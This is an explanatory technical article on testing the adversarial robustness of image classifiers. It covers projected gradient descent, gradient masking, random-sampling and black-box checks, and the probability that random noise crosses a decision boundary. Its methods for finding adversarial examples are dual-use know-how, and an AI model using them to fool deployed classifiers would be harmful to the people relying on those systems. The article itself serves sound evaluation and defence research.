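# Random sampling and black-box attacks as checks on the adversarial robustness of neural networks

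## How robustness is tested and why gradient-based attacks can mislead

An image classifier is a neural network that takes in the numbers making up a picture and returns a score for each class, such as "cat" or "ship". An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within stated limits, so that the network misclassifies it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and papers normally evaluate them by reporting how often the network still gives the right answer under attack. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most proposed defences quickly turn out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

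One common reason a test overstates a network's robustness is that it relies on gradients that are useless for finding adversarial examples. Two checks that need fairly little computation can catch this. A researcher can try a large number of random perturbations, or run a search that uses only the network's outputs. If either finds an adversarial example that the gradient-based attack missed, the reported robustness is too high.

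### Threat models and the ε-ball

A robustness claim needs a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, what they may change and what they know. Usually the attacker wants the network to give any wrong label and may change the input by at most a perturbation budget, ε. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network, including its weights, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

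Much of this work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard budgets for this dataset as 8/255 under the l∞ norm and 0.5 under the l2 norm. The l∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single number, so with ε = 8/255 all 3,072 numbers may move up or down at the same time, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The l2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The inputs within the budget make up the ε-ball, which is a round ball under l2 and a cube under l∞.

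These budgets permit different attacks. A perturbation that moves every number by the full 8/255 has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. An attacker with the l2 budget could instead move a single number by half its range, which the l∞ limit forbids.

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly after an attack. True robust accuracy counts an image only if the network classifies every point in its ε-ball correctly. Checking every point is impossible in practice. Even if each of an image's 3,072 numbers takes only whole brightness steps, it has 17 permitted values (fewer near pure black or white), which gives up to 17^3,072, or roughly 10^3,780, images to check.

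Carlini and colleagues want robustness tests to measure worst-case behaviour as well as security. Worst-case behaviour depends on whether an adversarial example exists, not on whether anyone could exploit it, so the realism of the white-box threat model matters less here than it does for security. Some people think the threat model is unrealistic. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) make a fair point about security in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*: an attacker with enough access to alter a system's pixels and read its weights might as well alter the prediction directly.

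### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to look for adversarial examples is a gradient-based attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss: 3,072 derivatives, one for each input number, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that number increases. Under the l∞ norm the attack runs like this:

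1. Start at a random point in the ε-ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move each number by a small fixed step in whichever direction raises the loss, using only the sign of its derivative.
4. Clip any number that has left the ε-ball back to the edge, and return to step 2.

In symbols, with α for the step size, Π for the clipping, L for the loss, θ for the network's weights and y for the correct label, each round computes

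x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))).

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD to attack networks and to train them on the adversarial examples it found. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly. A single large gradient step, an older attack called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), cut this to 56.1%. Seven PGD steps of size 2/255 cut it to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%.

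They had some reason to trust PGD. For a handful of images, they restarted it from 100,000 random points and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but conceded that there might be isolated points with a much higher loss that such attacks would not find.

### A failed attack gives only an upper bound

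That network now has three different scores under attack, and none of them is its true robust accuracy. When an attack succeeds on an image, anyone can confirm it by feeding the altered picture to the network and seeing the wrong label. When an attack fails, it shows only that this search, with these settings, found no such picture. Every measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can only lower it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, later ran their four-attack ensemble, AutoAttack, on a CIFAR-10 network from the same work and lowered its reported score from 47.04% to 44.04%.

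Ordinary test accuracy can come out too high or too low by chance, and testing on more images reduces that error. More images don't correct a robustness score that is too high because the attack failed. AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, but Scionis and colleagues still complain that a high score there may mean either a strong defence or a weak attack, with no way to tell which.

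A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof. For one network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Croce and Hein cite a proved lower bound of 93.32% and measured 93.96% with their attacks, so the true robust accuracy is known to within one percentage point. Such a narrow range is unusual. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues described such proofs as often computationally intractable even for modestly sized networks.

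Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, gave the error a name. The true adversarial risk, L, is the average over test inputs of the worst loss anywhere in the ε-ball. The measured risk, L̂, is the average loss at the points that a particular attack f actually returns. The difference is the network's obscurity to that attack:

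Obscurity(θ, f) = L(θ) − L̂(θ, f).

If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the measured robust accuracy minus the true robust accuracy, and it cannot be negative. It usually can't be computed because L is unknown, but any stronger attack gives a lower bound on obscurity.

In an extreme case, Mądry and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network on FGSM examples alone. It scored 95.1% against FGSM, which is suspicious because it scored only 90.3% on untouched images. Against PGD it scored 0.0%. Its obscurity to FGSM was therefore about 95 percentage points, and its obscurity to PGD was zero. Obscurity depends on both the network and the attack, so a report that a network withstood an attack is incomplete unless it names the attack.

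### How gradients go wrong

A model has gradient masking when adversarial examples exist but its gradients do not lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and judged that seven relied on gradient masking. They call the masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from the defence's design, and they divide obfuscated gradients into three kinds.

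**Shattered gradients** are gradients that do not exist or are incorrect, typically because the defence contains a step that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds every input number to the nearest tenth before it reaches the network, for example, pixel values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. A tiny change to the input therefore has no effect, and the derivative is zero. PGD multiplies the derivatives of successive steps together, so it gets zero for the whole network and never moves from its starting point. Yet raising 0.52 by the permitted 8/255 gives 0.551, which rounds to 0.6. The network then receives a change of 0.1, about three times what the attacker was allowed, so the rounding has made this pixel easier to exploit while preventing PGD from finding the exploit. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that JPEG compression has a similar effect, and *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026)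 describes the same false security in heavily quantised networks, which store their internal values at low precision.

**Stochastic gradients** come from randomness in the defence. Suppose the defence tosses a coin for each query (one evaluation of the network on one input) and mirrors the picture left to right if the coin lands heads. A gradient computed on heads shows how to change the picture to fool the network when the picture is mirrored. If the next toss is tails, that change was computed for the wrong version of the picture. An attacker who knows about the coin can compute the gradient over many tosses and follow the average, a method Athalye and colleagues call Expectation over Transformation.

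**Vanishing and exploding gradients** tend to arise when a defence runs its input through many rounds of computation, because the derivative of the whole is a product with one factor per round. If each of fifty rounds contributes a factor of 0.1, the product is 10⁻⁵⁰, which is too small for single-precision arithmetic to represent, so the computer stores zero. If each factor is 10, the product overflows.

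Masking can also happen without any exotic component. The usual loss, cross-entropy, depends on the probabilities that the network computes from its raw scores, and Croce and Hein show that multiplying all the scores by a constant can wipe out the gradient while leaving every decision the same. Say there are two classes and the correct one leads by 5. The wrong class gets a probability of about 0.7%. Multiply both scores by 100 and that probability falls to around 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero and takes the gradient with it. They found a published CIFAR-10 network with nearly this defect. It had 81.30% accuracy on untouched images, and their improved version of PGD, using cross-entropy, only got it down to 79.67%. For ordinary PGD, dividing the scores by a constant was enough to give a much more accurate result. (The network's creators had not been taken in: their own reported figure was 43.17%.)

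In each of these cases the adversarial examples are still there. Only the route that PGD takes to them has gone.

### Why the checks work in one direction

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, because it can ignore the weights and run the same search. The best white-box attack must therefore succeed on every image where some black-box attack succeeds. If PGD fails on an image but a black-box attack finds an adversarial example within the same ε-ball, then the robust accuracy measured with PGD was too high, whatever caused PGD to fail.

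The black-box methods differ in how much they take from each answer:

- Random sampling draws independent perturbations from the ε-ball, often many thousands per image, and tests each one without using the earlier results.
- Score-based attacks use the class scores that the network returns to choose what to try next.
- Decision-based attacks use only the label that the network chose.

Random sampling and black-box attacks don't need the network's derivatives, so a rounding step or a vanished gradient does not stop them as it stops PGD. Croce and Hein also ran Square Attack, a score-based method, on the CIFAR-10 network with the oversized scores. Robust accuracy was 47.99% under Square Attack and 79.67% under the gradient-based attack, so at least 3,168 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.

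Mądry and colleagues encountered this problem with their own MNIST network, which they had trained for l∞ robustness and then tested under l2. PGD could not find adversarial examples even at ε = 4.5, a distortion large enough to change what digit a person would see. A decision-based attack showed that the network was far more brittle than the PGD result suggested. They suggest that PGD probably failed because the first layer had learned, without being designed to, to threshold its inputs, much like the rounding step above.

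When a black-box attack succeeds where a gradient-based attack failed, gradient masking is the obvious explanation, but the gradient-based attack may also have had too few steps or a badly chosen step size. Carlini and colleagues advise looking at the images on which only the black-box attack succeeded. They also advise comparing attacks image by image in general, since an attack that is weaker on average can still succeed on a few images where the stronger one fails.

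The reverse result, where the black-box attack does worse than PGD, is much weaker evidence, because the gradients may be fine or both attacks may be poor. Croce and Hein give an example of the second case. On one CIFAR-10 defence, Square Attack left 64.22% robust accuracy and their cross-entropy version of PGD left 59.09%. The white-box attack was stronger, as expected, so a researcher who stopped there would have seen no problem. Two other gradient-based attacks then lowered robust accuracy to 33.61% and 31.19%, and the four together lowered it to 29.35%. Black-box attacks also don't guarantee success, a limitation that *Contract And Conquer* (2026) attributes to the known methods generally.

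Papers nevertheless often infer that there is no gradient masking when black-box attacks do no better than gradient-based ones. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, a score-based attack, on a range of classifiers. SPSA was weaker on most of them, which the paper takes as confirmation that gradient masking is absent. That conclusion is too strong, although the same comparison also exposed masking in one model, and that inference is sound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) is more careful, calling the weaker Square Attack result "consistent with the expected behavior". *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) goes further. It reports success rates of 24.3% for Square Attack and 18.7% for a decision-based attack, and treats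 their similarity to its gradient-based results as a sign of "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". A robust model would produce similar success rates, but so would a model on which every attack in the comparison was weak.

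## The random-sampling check and its shrinking distortion limit

Random sampling is the easiest of these checks to program, and the published instructions for it are only a few sentences long. They differ on how many times to repeat the sampling, and they omit a detail that determines whether the search ever reaches the budget it is supposed to test.

### The published advice

In 2018 Athalye and colleagues listed five signs of gradient masking. Four are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, a black-box attack beats a white-box one, an attack with no distortion limit still fails on some images, and raising the distortion limit brings no extra successes. The other is that randomly sampling 100,000 or more points in the ε-ball turns up adversarial examples when gradient-based attacks find none.

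Carlini then added a shrinking limit in a 2018 blog post, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*. He advised starting with random points far from the original image and, after each adversarial example, accepting only strictly smaller distortions. He suggested Gaussian or uniform noise, and about a hundred images with a few hundred thousand samples. He has since marked the post as out of date and refers readers to the 2019 paper by Carlini and colleagues, which repeats this advice almost word for word. The paper's checklist gives a different figure, 10,000 or more draws per image, among the special-case tests, which Carlini and colleagues consider unnecessary for many evaluations.

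So a researcher can cite 10,000, 100,000 or several hundred thousand draws, but none of these figures comes with a derivation. None depends on the size of the image, the budget, or the rarity of the adversarial examples the check should catch. No one has revised the figures either. The 2019 paper's source files, which *adv eval paper* reproduces, contain later changes to the advice on running gradient-based attacks for long enough, but the paragraph on random sampling is unchanged.

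"A few hundred thousand" could also mean either the number of samples per image or the total. A total would allow only about 3,000 per image, well short of the checklist's minimum, so per image is the better reading. At 300,000 samples for each of 100 images, the check takes 30 million queries. The samples don't depend on one another, so a graphics card can process them in large batches, and at 10,000 images a second the whole run takes 50 minutes. That is practical, but it is more work than a thorough PGD run on the same hundred images. With 1,000 steps from each of ten starting points per image, PGD needs a million gradient computations, each taking a few times as much computation as a query. Random sampling is attractive because it takes a few lines of code and has almost nothing to tune.

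### Drawing the noise

Under the l∞ norm, drawing a uniform point from the ε-ball is simple: choose each of the 3,072 changes independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. The l2 ball needs more care. Drawing from the surrounding cube and throwing away points outside the ball would never finish, since the ball fills only about 10^−4,390 of the cube. The standard method is to build the direction and the length separately:

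1. Draw 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers. Together they have no preferred direction.
2. Divide them by their l2 length, which gives a random point on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Multiply by ε · U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and d is the number of input values, here 3,072.

The power 1/d is there because the share of the ball within distance r of the centre is (r/ε)^d.

The next step is to clip the noisy image, because a pixel can't be darker than black or brighter than white. Clipping never lengthens a perturbation and can shorten it a lot. On an all-black image, it removes roughly half the changes, so noise drawn at an l2 length of 0.5 ends up at about 0.35. The search should therefore measure the distortion after clipping.

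Many implementations skip the U^(1/d) factor and put all the noise on the surface of the ball. Under l2 this makes almost no difference, because a uniform draw already has an average length of 0.9997ε. Under l∞ the effect depends on how the surface is sampled. Scaling the noise so that its largest change is exactly ε makes almost no difference, because the largest change in a uniform draw is already close to ε. Sampling the cube's corners, where every input value changes by +ε or −ε, makes a large difference. At ε = 8/255, a corner is at an l2 distance of 1.74 from the original image, compared with 1.00 for a typical uniform draw. If the network's scores respond roughly linearly to small changes, corner noise moves them about 1.7 times as far. Corners are therefore the better choice against an ordinary network, though sampling only corners will miss an adversarial region inside the cube.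 Trying both takes little compute.

### The shrinking limit, and why it barely shrinks

For an image x that the network classifies correctly, Carlini's procedure looks like this:

```
limit ← a large starting distortion, well above ε
best  ← none
repeat N times:
    δ  ← random perturbation with distortion below limit
    x′ ← x + δ, clipped to valid pixel values
    r  ← distortion of x′ from x
    if the network mislabels x′ and r < limit:
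        best  ← x′
        limit ← r
return best and limit
```

If the "random perturbation" δ is drawn uniformly from the ball, nearly every draw lands just inside the current limit. In 3,072 dimensions, about 95% of the ball's volume lies in the outermost 0.1% of its radius, and the chance of landing within half the limit is 2^−3,072, or about 10^−925. The same is true of the l∞ cube. A hit (a draw that is adversarial) therefore lowers the limit by very little.

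If the hit probability does not depend on the size of the perturbation, a hit has distortion limit · U^(1/d), just like any other draw, where U is uniform between 0 and 1 and d is the number of dimensions. The average of ln U is −1, so each hit lowers the logarithm of the limit by 1/d on average. After k hits, the limit is about e^(−k/d) times its original value. Halving it takes about d · ln 2 hits, or about 2,100 for 3,072 dimensions.

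Suppose a researcher wants to test a network at 8/255, starts the search at 32/255, and gets a hit on one draw in a hundred. The recommended 300,000 samples produce 3,000 hits, which lower the limit to about 12/255. The search ends without having drawn any perturbation inside the 8/255 budget. Real searches will usually do worse, because hits tend to become rarer as the noise gets smaller (the next section explains why). The search then needs more draws for each hit, and the hits lie even closer to the current limit.

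Carlini's post also allows Gaussian noise, which can halve the limit in about 70 hits instead of 2,100 if the researcher rescales the noise after every hit so that its average l2 length equals the new limit. In 3,072 dimensions, the length of Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of about 1.3% of its average. Half the rescaled draws are too long and don't count, but each hit among the others lowers the limit by about 1%. If the researcher leaves the noise at its original strength, the search soon stalls, because only about one draw in 20,000 is 5% shorter than average. Neither the post nor the paper specifies whether to rescale the noise.

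### Faster ways to shrink it

**A fixed cut.** The smallest change to the procedure is to set the new limit some way below the distortion just found, say at 95% of it. Halving the limit then takes 14 hits. In the example above, 28 hits are enough to get from 32/255 to below 8/255. At one hit per hundred draws, they use about 2,800 samples and leave more than 297,000 for the budget itself. If random noise can find adversarial examples at 97% of the last distortion but not at 95%, the search draws at 95% until its samples run out and reports a figure slightly too high. It can avoid this by raising the limit part of the way back after a long run without hits. An even simpler version works under l∞ for attacks that change pixels by whole brightness steps. It only requires each new distortion to be strictly smaller than the last, which makes it at least 1/255 smaller, so 24 hits are enough to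 get from 32/255 to 8/255.

The search can pick a random direction and then separately choose the size of the distortion, uniformly between zero and the limit. If hits were equally likely at every size, halving the limit would take fewer than two hits on average. They usually aren't, and half the draws now produce distortions smaller than half the limit. If hits occur only in the top tenth of the range, nine draws in ten are wasted, though this is still a much smaller penalty than needing 2,100 hits to halve the limit.

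Bisection tracks two distortion limits, a lower one at which the search has found no adversarial example and an upper one at which it has found at least one. Each round draws a batch of samples at the midpoint. If any sample is adversarial, the midpoint becomes the new upper limit, and otherwise it becomes the new lower limit. Five rounds narrow a range of 32/255 to 1/255. However, a batch can miss adversarial examples that exist at its distortion, and the search then never samples below that distortion again. Splitting 300,000 samples over five rounds leaves 60,000 per round, and if one sample in 60,000 is adversarial on average, a batch contains none more than a third of the time.

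The search pulls each hit back towards the original image. The network is wrong at x + δ and right at x, so its answer changes somewhere on the straight line between them. Ten rounds of bisection, at one query each, find such a change to within a thousandth of the line's length. This can turn a hit at a large distortion into one at a much smaller distortion without another lucky sample. The distortion of the shortened perturbation becomes the new limit, and the search continues with fresh random directions.

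Bisection along a line can miss the nearest adversarial example on it. Suppose the network is wrong at the full length of δ, right at half the length, and wrong again between 20% and 30%. Bisection tests the halfway point, gets a correct answer, and spends its remaining queries on the outer half. Testing the line in steps of 1% would find the inner region, but would take up to a hundred queries instead of ten.

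Such cases can arise naturally. A network has to assign some label to pure noise. Suppose that label is "frog". As the noise on a picture of a frog increases, the label might change from "frog" to "bird" and then back to "frog". A search that starts with very heavy noise gets no hits, so the limit never moves and the search never samples the moderate noise that would have worked. This happens with every rule that waits for a hit before shrinking, except the one that draws the size separately. For the same reason, sampling at 16/255 is no substitute for sampling at 8/255. The larger cube contains the smaller one, but random draws from the larger cube practically never land in the smaller one.

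### A smallest distortion or a yes-or-no answer

The alternative is to keep the limit fixed and draw every sample at the budget in the robustness claim, as Athalye and colleagues describe. This shows, for each image, whether random noise within ε fooled the network. The shrinking schedule instead gives the smallest distortion at which it found an adversarial example.

The number is more informative in one respect, because one set of searches yields a whole curve of upper bounds on robust accuracy. The bound at any given budget is the share of images whose smallest distortion found is above that budget. But most of the samples come from large distortions and provide no evidence about small ones. The search that stopped at 12/255 does not test robustness at 8/255, however many samples it used.

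To test a robustness claim at a stated ε, it makes sense to draw most of the samples at ε. Some should be drawn at smaller sizes such as ε/2 and ε/4, because adversarial examples there also lie within ε, and samples at the full budget would miss them. Carlini and colleagues consider an attack probably flawed if its success rate falls as its budget grows. With random sampling at a single size, however, the rate can fall because the adversarial region lies closer to the original input. Counting a success at any smaller size as a success at the larger one prevents this drop.

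Starting the search at a large distortion is still useful as a test of the code. Carlini and colleagues point out that l∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognisable, and that a distortion of 0.5 can turn any picture solid grey. If a search at such distortions finds no misclassified version of any image, the most likely explanation is a bug. Misclassifications at these distortions are not evidence against the defence, since a person couldn't identify the picture either.

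### Comparing with the gradient-based attack, image by image

Average success rates don't show whether random sampling fools a network on images where a stronger attack failed. Suppose PGD fools a network on 55 images out of 100 and random sampling fools it on 5. If those 5 are among the 55, sampling adds nothing. If they are among the other 45, robust accuracy is at most 40% instead of 45%, and there are five images on which to investigate why PGD failed. Carlini and colleagues' checklist includes confirming that random noise succeeds less often than white-box attacks, but this network would pass in both cases because the success rates are the same. Their image-by-image comparison distinguishes the two cases by taking the best attack on each image before averaging over the images.

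*New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows how much the order of these two steps can matter. If two attacks each succeed on a different one of two images, each has a 50% success rate, but an attacker who tries both succeeds every time. With n such images and attacks, each attack succeeds 1/n of the time, and trying them all still succeeds every time. Goodfellow calls this combination "attack bundling" and notes that trying n random points amounts to bundling n attacks. With bundling, an image counts as robust only if PGD and every random draw fail on it.

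Smallest distortions also need to be compared image by image. Say a gradient-based attack needs l2 distortions of 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 on three images, and random sampling needs 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2. The medians, 0.4 and 1.4, make the gradient-based attack look far better, but on the third image it missed an adversarial example that random sampling found at 1.2. For a fair comparison, the gradient-based attack must also search for the smallest distortion. PGD works with a fixed distortion budget, so Carlini and colleagues suggest a binary search over the budget for each image.

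Comparing image by image also saves queries, because images on which PGD has already succeeded need no sampling. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a check of this kind, which sampled 100,000 random points in the ε-ball for each image that survived PGD and found no adversarial examples. On a test set of 10,000 images, its 44.83% robust accuracy under 40-step PGD would mean 4,483 survivors and about 448 million queries. The paper presents the result as part of its evidence that the defence does not rely on gradient masking, but it also reports that AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 39.43%. At least 5.4% of the test images therefore had adversarial examples that both PGD and the 100,000 random draws per image missed.

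*Towards Robust Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) also marks the random-sampling test as passed, but its argument appears to rest on how well gradient-based attacks did. The argument works for the several settings in which these attacks cut accuracy to 0%, because no images remain on which sampling could find an adversarial example that the attacks missed. Where some images survive, the test still requires random sampling.

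Randomised defences need one more step, because a hit may come from the defence's own randomness instead of the noise. If such a network mislabels the untouched image once in 10,000 queries, 300,000 perturbations that have no effect will still produce about 30 apparent hits. For bundling against random defences, Goodfellow suggests judging each candidate by its average result over repeated queries, and that works here too.

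### What the toolkits implement

A library's noise attack, run with its default settings, will usually draw far fewer samples than the published advice recommends. Foolbox, a Python library of attacks, has repeated-noise attacks that draw Gaussian or uniform noise of a fixed l2 size, or uniform noise of a fixed l∞ size. They test a fixed ε set by the user and have no shrinking limit. By default they draw 100 times per image, a hundredth of the checklist's minimum and a thousandth of Athalye and colleagues' figure. Users can raise this number by changing one setting. Foolbox also has versions for l2 noise that hold the size fixed after clipping, which avoids the problem with dark and bright pictures.

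Other attacks in Foolbox search for a small distortion. One mixes the image with increasing proportions of uniform noise until the network misclassifies it, with defaults of 1,000 random directions and 1,000 mixing steps. Another lowers the image's contrast and uses 15 rounds of bisection to find the smallest reduction that causes an error. The library's gradient-based DDN attack raises or lowers its distortion limit by a fixed 5% at each step.

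Older versions of Foolbox ran the schedule in the opposite direction, increasing the noise until the network made a mistake. Baidu's *Source code for perceptron.benchmarks.additive_noise* (2019) does the same. It goes through 10,000 noise levels between 0 and 1, draws once at each, and by default stops at the first hit. Because it starts small, it can't skip past an inner region as a shrinking search can, but with a single draw per level it has little chance of finding a rare one. The code also multiplies the noise by the level twice, so uniform noise at level 0.1 changes a pixel by at most 0.01, and 1,771 of the 10,000 draws stay within 8/255. Even if one draw in 10,000 were a hit at all of those levels, the search would pass 8/255 without a hit about five times in six.

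CleverHans, the library for which Goodfellow wrote the bundling code, includes a noise attack that makes only one uniform draw from the l∞ ball, clips it and returns it. The attack raises an error if the user asks for another norm. The documentation describes it as a weak attack and leaves repetition to bundling, so the user chooses the number of draws.

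## How often random noise crosses a decision boundary

The hit probability is the chance that one random perturbation is adversarial. It is easy to calculate when the boundary between the right label and a wrong one is flat. Real boundaries are only roughly flat, but the calculation still gives a good idea of how close a boundary has to be for random noise to cross it, and that distance is very small.

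### The calculation for a flat boundary

Suppose the network's decision boundary near an image is a plane at l2 distance ρ. The shortest adversarial perturbation is perpendicular to the plane and has length ρ. Any other perturbation crosses the plane only if its component in that direction is larger than ρ.

Random noise of length ε is bad at this because it splits its length among d perpendicular directions. The squares of its d components add up to ε², so a typical component has size ε/√d. When d is large, the component towards the plane follows a normal distribution almost exactly, with mean zero and standard deviation ε/√d. A hit needs this component to exceed ρ, which is √d · ρ/ε standard deviations, so

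hit probability ≈ 1 − Φ(√d · ρ/ε),

where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) describes the same thing geometrically. The noise lands on a sphere around the image, the plane slices off a cap, and the hit probability is the cap's share of the sphere.

For a CIFAR-10 image d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, which gives:

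| Noise length ÷ distance to boundary (ε/ρ) | Hit probability | Expected hits in 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 10⁻²⁸ | about 10⁻²³ |
| 10 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0015 |
| 13 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 |
| 15 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 11 |
| 20 | 0.0028 | 280 |
| 30 | 0.032 | 3,200 |

A single step along the gradient crosses the same boundary when ε/ρ is above 1, while random sampling with 100,000 draws needs a ratio of about 13.0. Under the l2 budget of 0.5, the boundary would have to be within 0.038 of the image for random sampling to reach it. Changing one of the image's 3,072 numbers by ten brightness steps moves it about that far.

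Extra draws barely reduce the required ratio, because the tail of the normal distribution falls so steeply. The ratio is 11.7 with a million draws and 9.2 with a billion. The disagreement in the published advice therefore matters less than it seems to, because the required ratio is 14.9 with 10,000 draws and 12.3 with 300,000.

The size of the image matters more. An MNIST digit has 784 pixel values, and 100,000 draws find a boundary when the noise is 6.6 times as long as the distance to it. For a colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), the ratio is 91.

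### Corner noise and uniform noise under l∞

In the l∞ version, a linear score f(x) = w·x + b changes sign at the boundary. An attacker who moves every input number by ε in the worst direction changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The l∞ distance to the boundary is therefore ρ = |f(x)|/‖w‖₁, and a cube growing around the image first touches the boundary at a corner (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*).

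Random corner noise also moves every number by ε, but with random signs, so most of the changes cancel. The score then changes by a random amount with standard deviation ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the l2 length of the weights. This gives

hit probability (corners) ≈ 1 − Φ((ρ/ε) · ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂).

Noise drawn uniformly from the cube has a standard deviation of ε/√3 per number, so the quantity inside Φ is √3 times as large. This is the factor of 1.7 between corner and uniform noise from the previous section.

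The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1 to √d. If only one input number matters, the ratio is 1 and random noise does nearly as well as a gradient. For weights pointing in a random direction, Franceschi and colleagues' formula gives about 0.80√d, or 44 for CIFAR-10. Expecting one hit in 100,000 draws then requires an ε/ρ of 10.4 for corner noise and 18.0 for uniform noise. When ε/ρ is 12, corner noise hits about once in 9,000 draws and uniform noise about once in 11 billion. A researcher who takes "random points in the ε-ball" literally and samples uniformly therefore loses nearly all of the check's power against a smooth network.

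### Random noise against the worst case

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that for linear classifiers, the distance to the boundary along a random direction is, with high probability, √d times the shortest (worst-case) distance, up to constants. If an attacker instead picks m random directions and looks for the best combination of them, the gap shrinks to √(d/m). With m at 1% of d, the perturbation is ten times as long as the shortest one. For CIFAR-10, that is about 31 directions, and a good search over their combinations could reach boundaries that a million independent draws would usually miss.

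They extended both results to curved boundaries, provided the curvature is small enough. They measured the gap on 1,000 images per network, with m at 1% of d. It was 1.10 times the predicted √(d/m) for a small CIFAR-10 network and 1.04 times for VGG-19, a large ImageNet network.

The agreement is impressive, but those tests went no lower than m = d/100, and the random-sampling check uses single directions (m = 1). The theorem's curvature condition gets stricter as m falls. For one direction in 3,072 dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be more than 15,000 times the boundary's distance from the image. The curvature that Fawzi and colleagues estimated from two-dimensional slices met the condition only down to about m = d/1,000.

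*A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) proves that a large family of untrained networks is nearly linear over short distances. For an input of length √d and a network with one hidden layer and random weights, the output is around 1 in size, and the gradient has roughly constant length and hardly changes over distances much smaller than √d. One gradient step of constant length therefore flips the output's sign with high probability. Random noise of length ε shifts the output by only about ε/√d, so it would have to be about as long as the input to flip the sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) extends the result to more kinds of hidden unit. Training can change this. Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarially trained networks can resist single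 gradient steps and still fall to multi-step attacks.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) considers linear regression with Gaussian inputs. Making the model withstand all but a fixed small share of perturbations lowers its accuracy, but the drop shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. The drop does not shrink if the model must withstand every perturbation. In this regression setting at least, a high-dimensional model can pass a random-noise test with almost no drop in accuracy.

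### Errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, ran the flat-boundary calculation backwards. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per input number has a length of about σ√d, so √d cancels out of the formula. If the network mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, a flat boundary must be at distance

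ρ = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ).

In their example, a 1% error rate under noise with σ = 0.1 means the decision boundary is 0.23 away from the original input. The noisy copies are 5.54 away from the input, more than twenty times as far.

They then checked this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level σ that gave a 1% error rate and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that PGD could find. Most images fell close to the line predicted for a flat boundary. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network deviated most, with random noise causing errors somewhat more often than the distance to the boundary alone would suggest.

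Another experiment by Ford and colleagues supports the idea that the boundary is flat. On one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time, and each noisy copy was about 2.8 from the original. They averaged many of the mislabelled copies. The average was only 0.33 from the original, and the network still mislabelled it. A flat boundary would produce this result, because averaging cancels the parts of the noise parallel to the boundary and leaves the part pointing towards it, which all the errors share.

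The formula can predict distances well and still predict hit probabilities poorly, though. PGD found an error 0.12 from that image, which implies a hit rate of 0.8% instead of the actual 1.7%. On an ImageNet picture of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula puts that boundary at 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 that PGD found, but a flat boundary at 0.189 implies a hit rate nine times the real one. Franceschi and colleagues also report accurate predictions for VGG-19, at a hit rate of 1.5%. All these tests are at hit rates of around 0.1% to a few percent. The random-sampling check operates at 10⁻⁵ and below, where the formula is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

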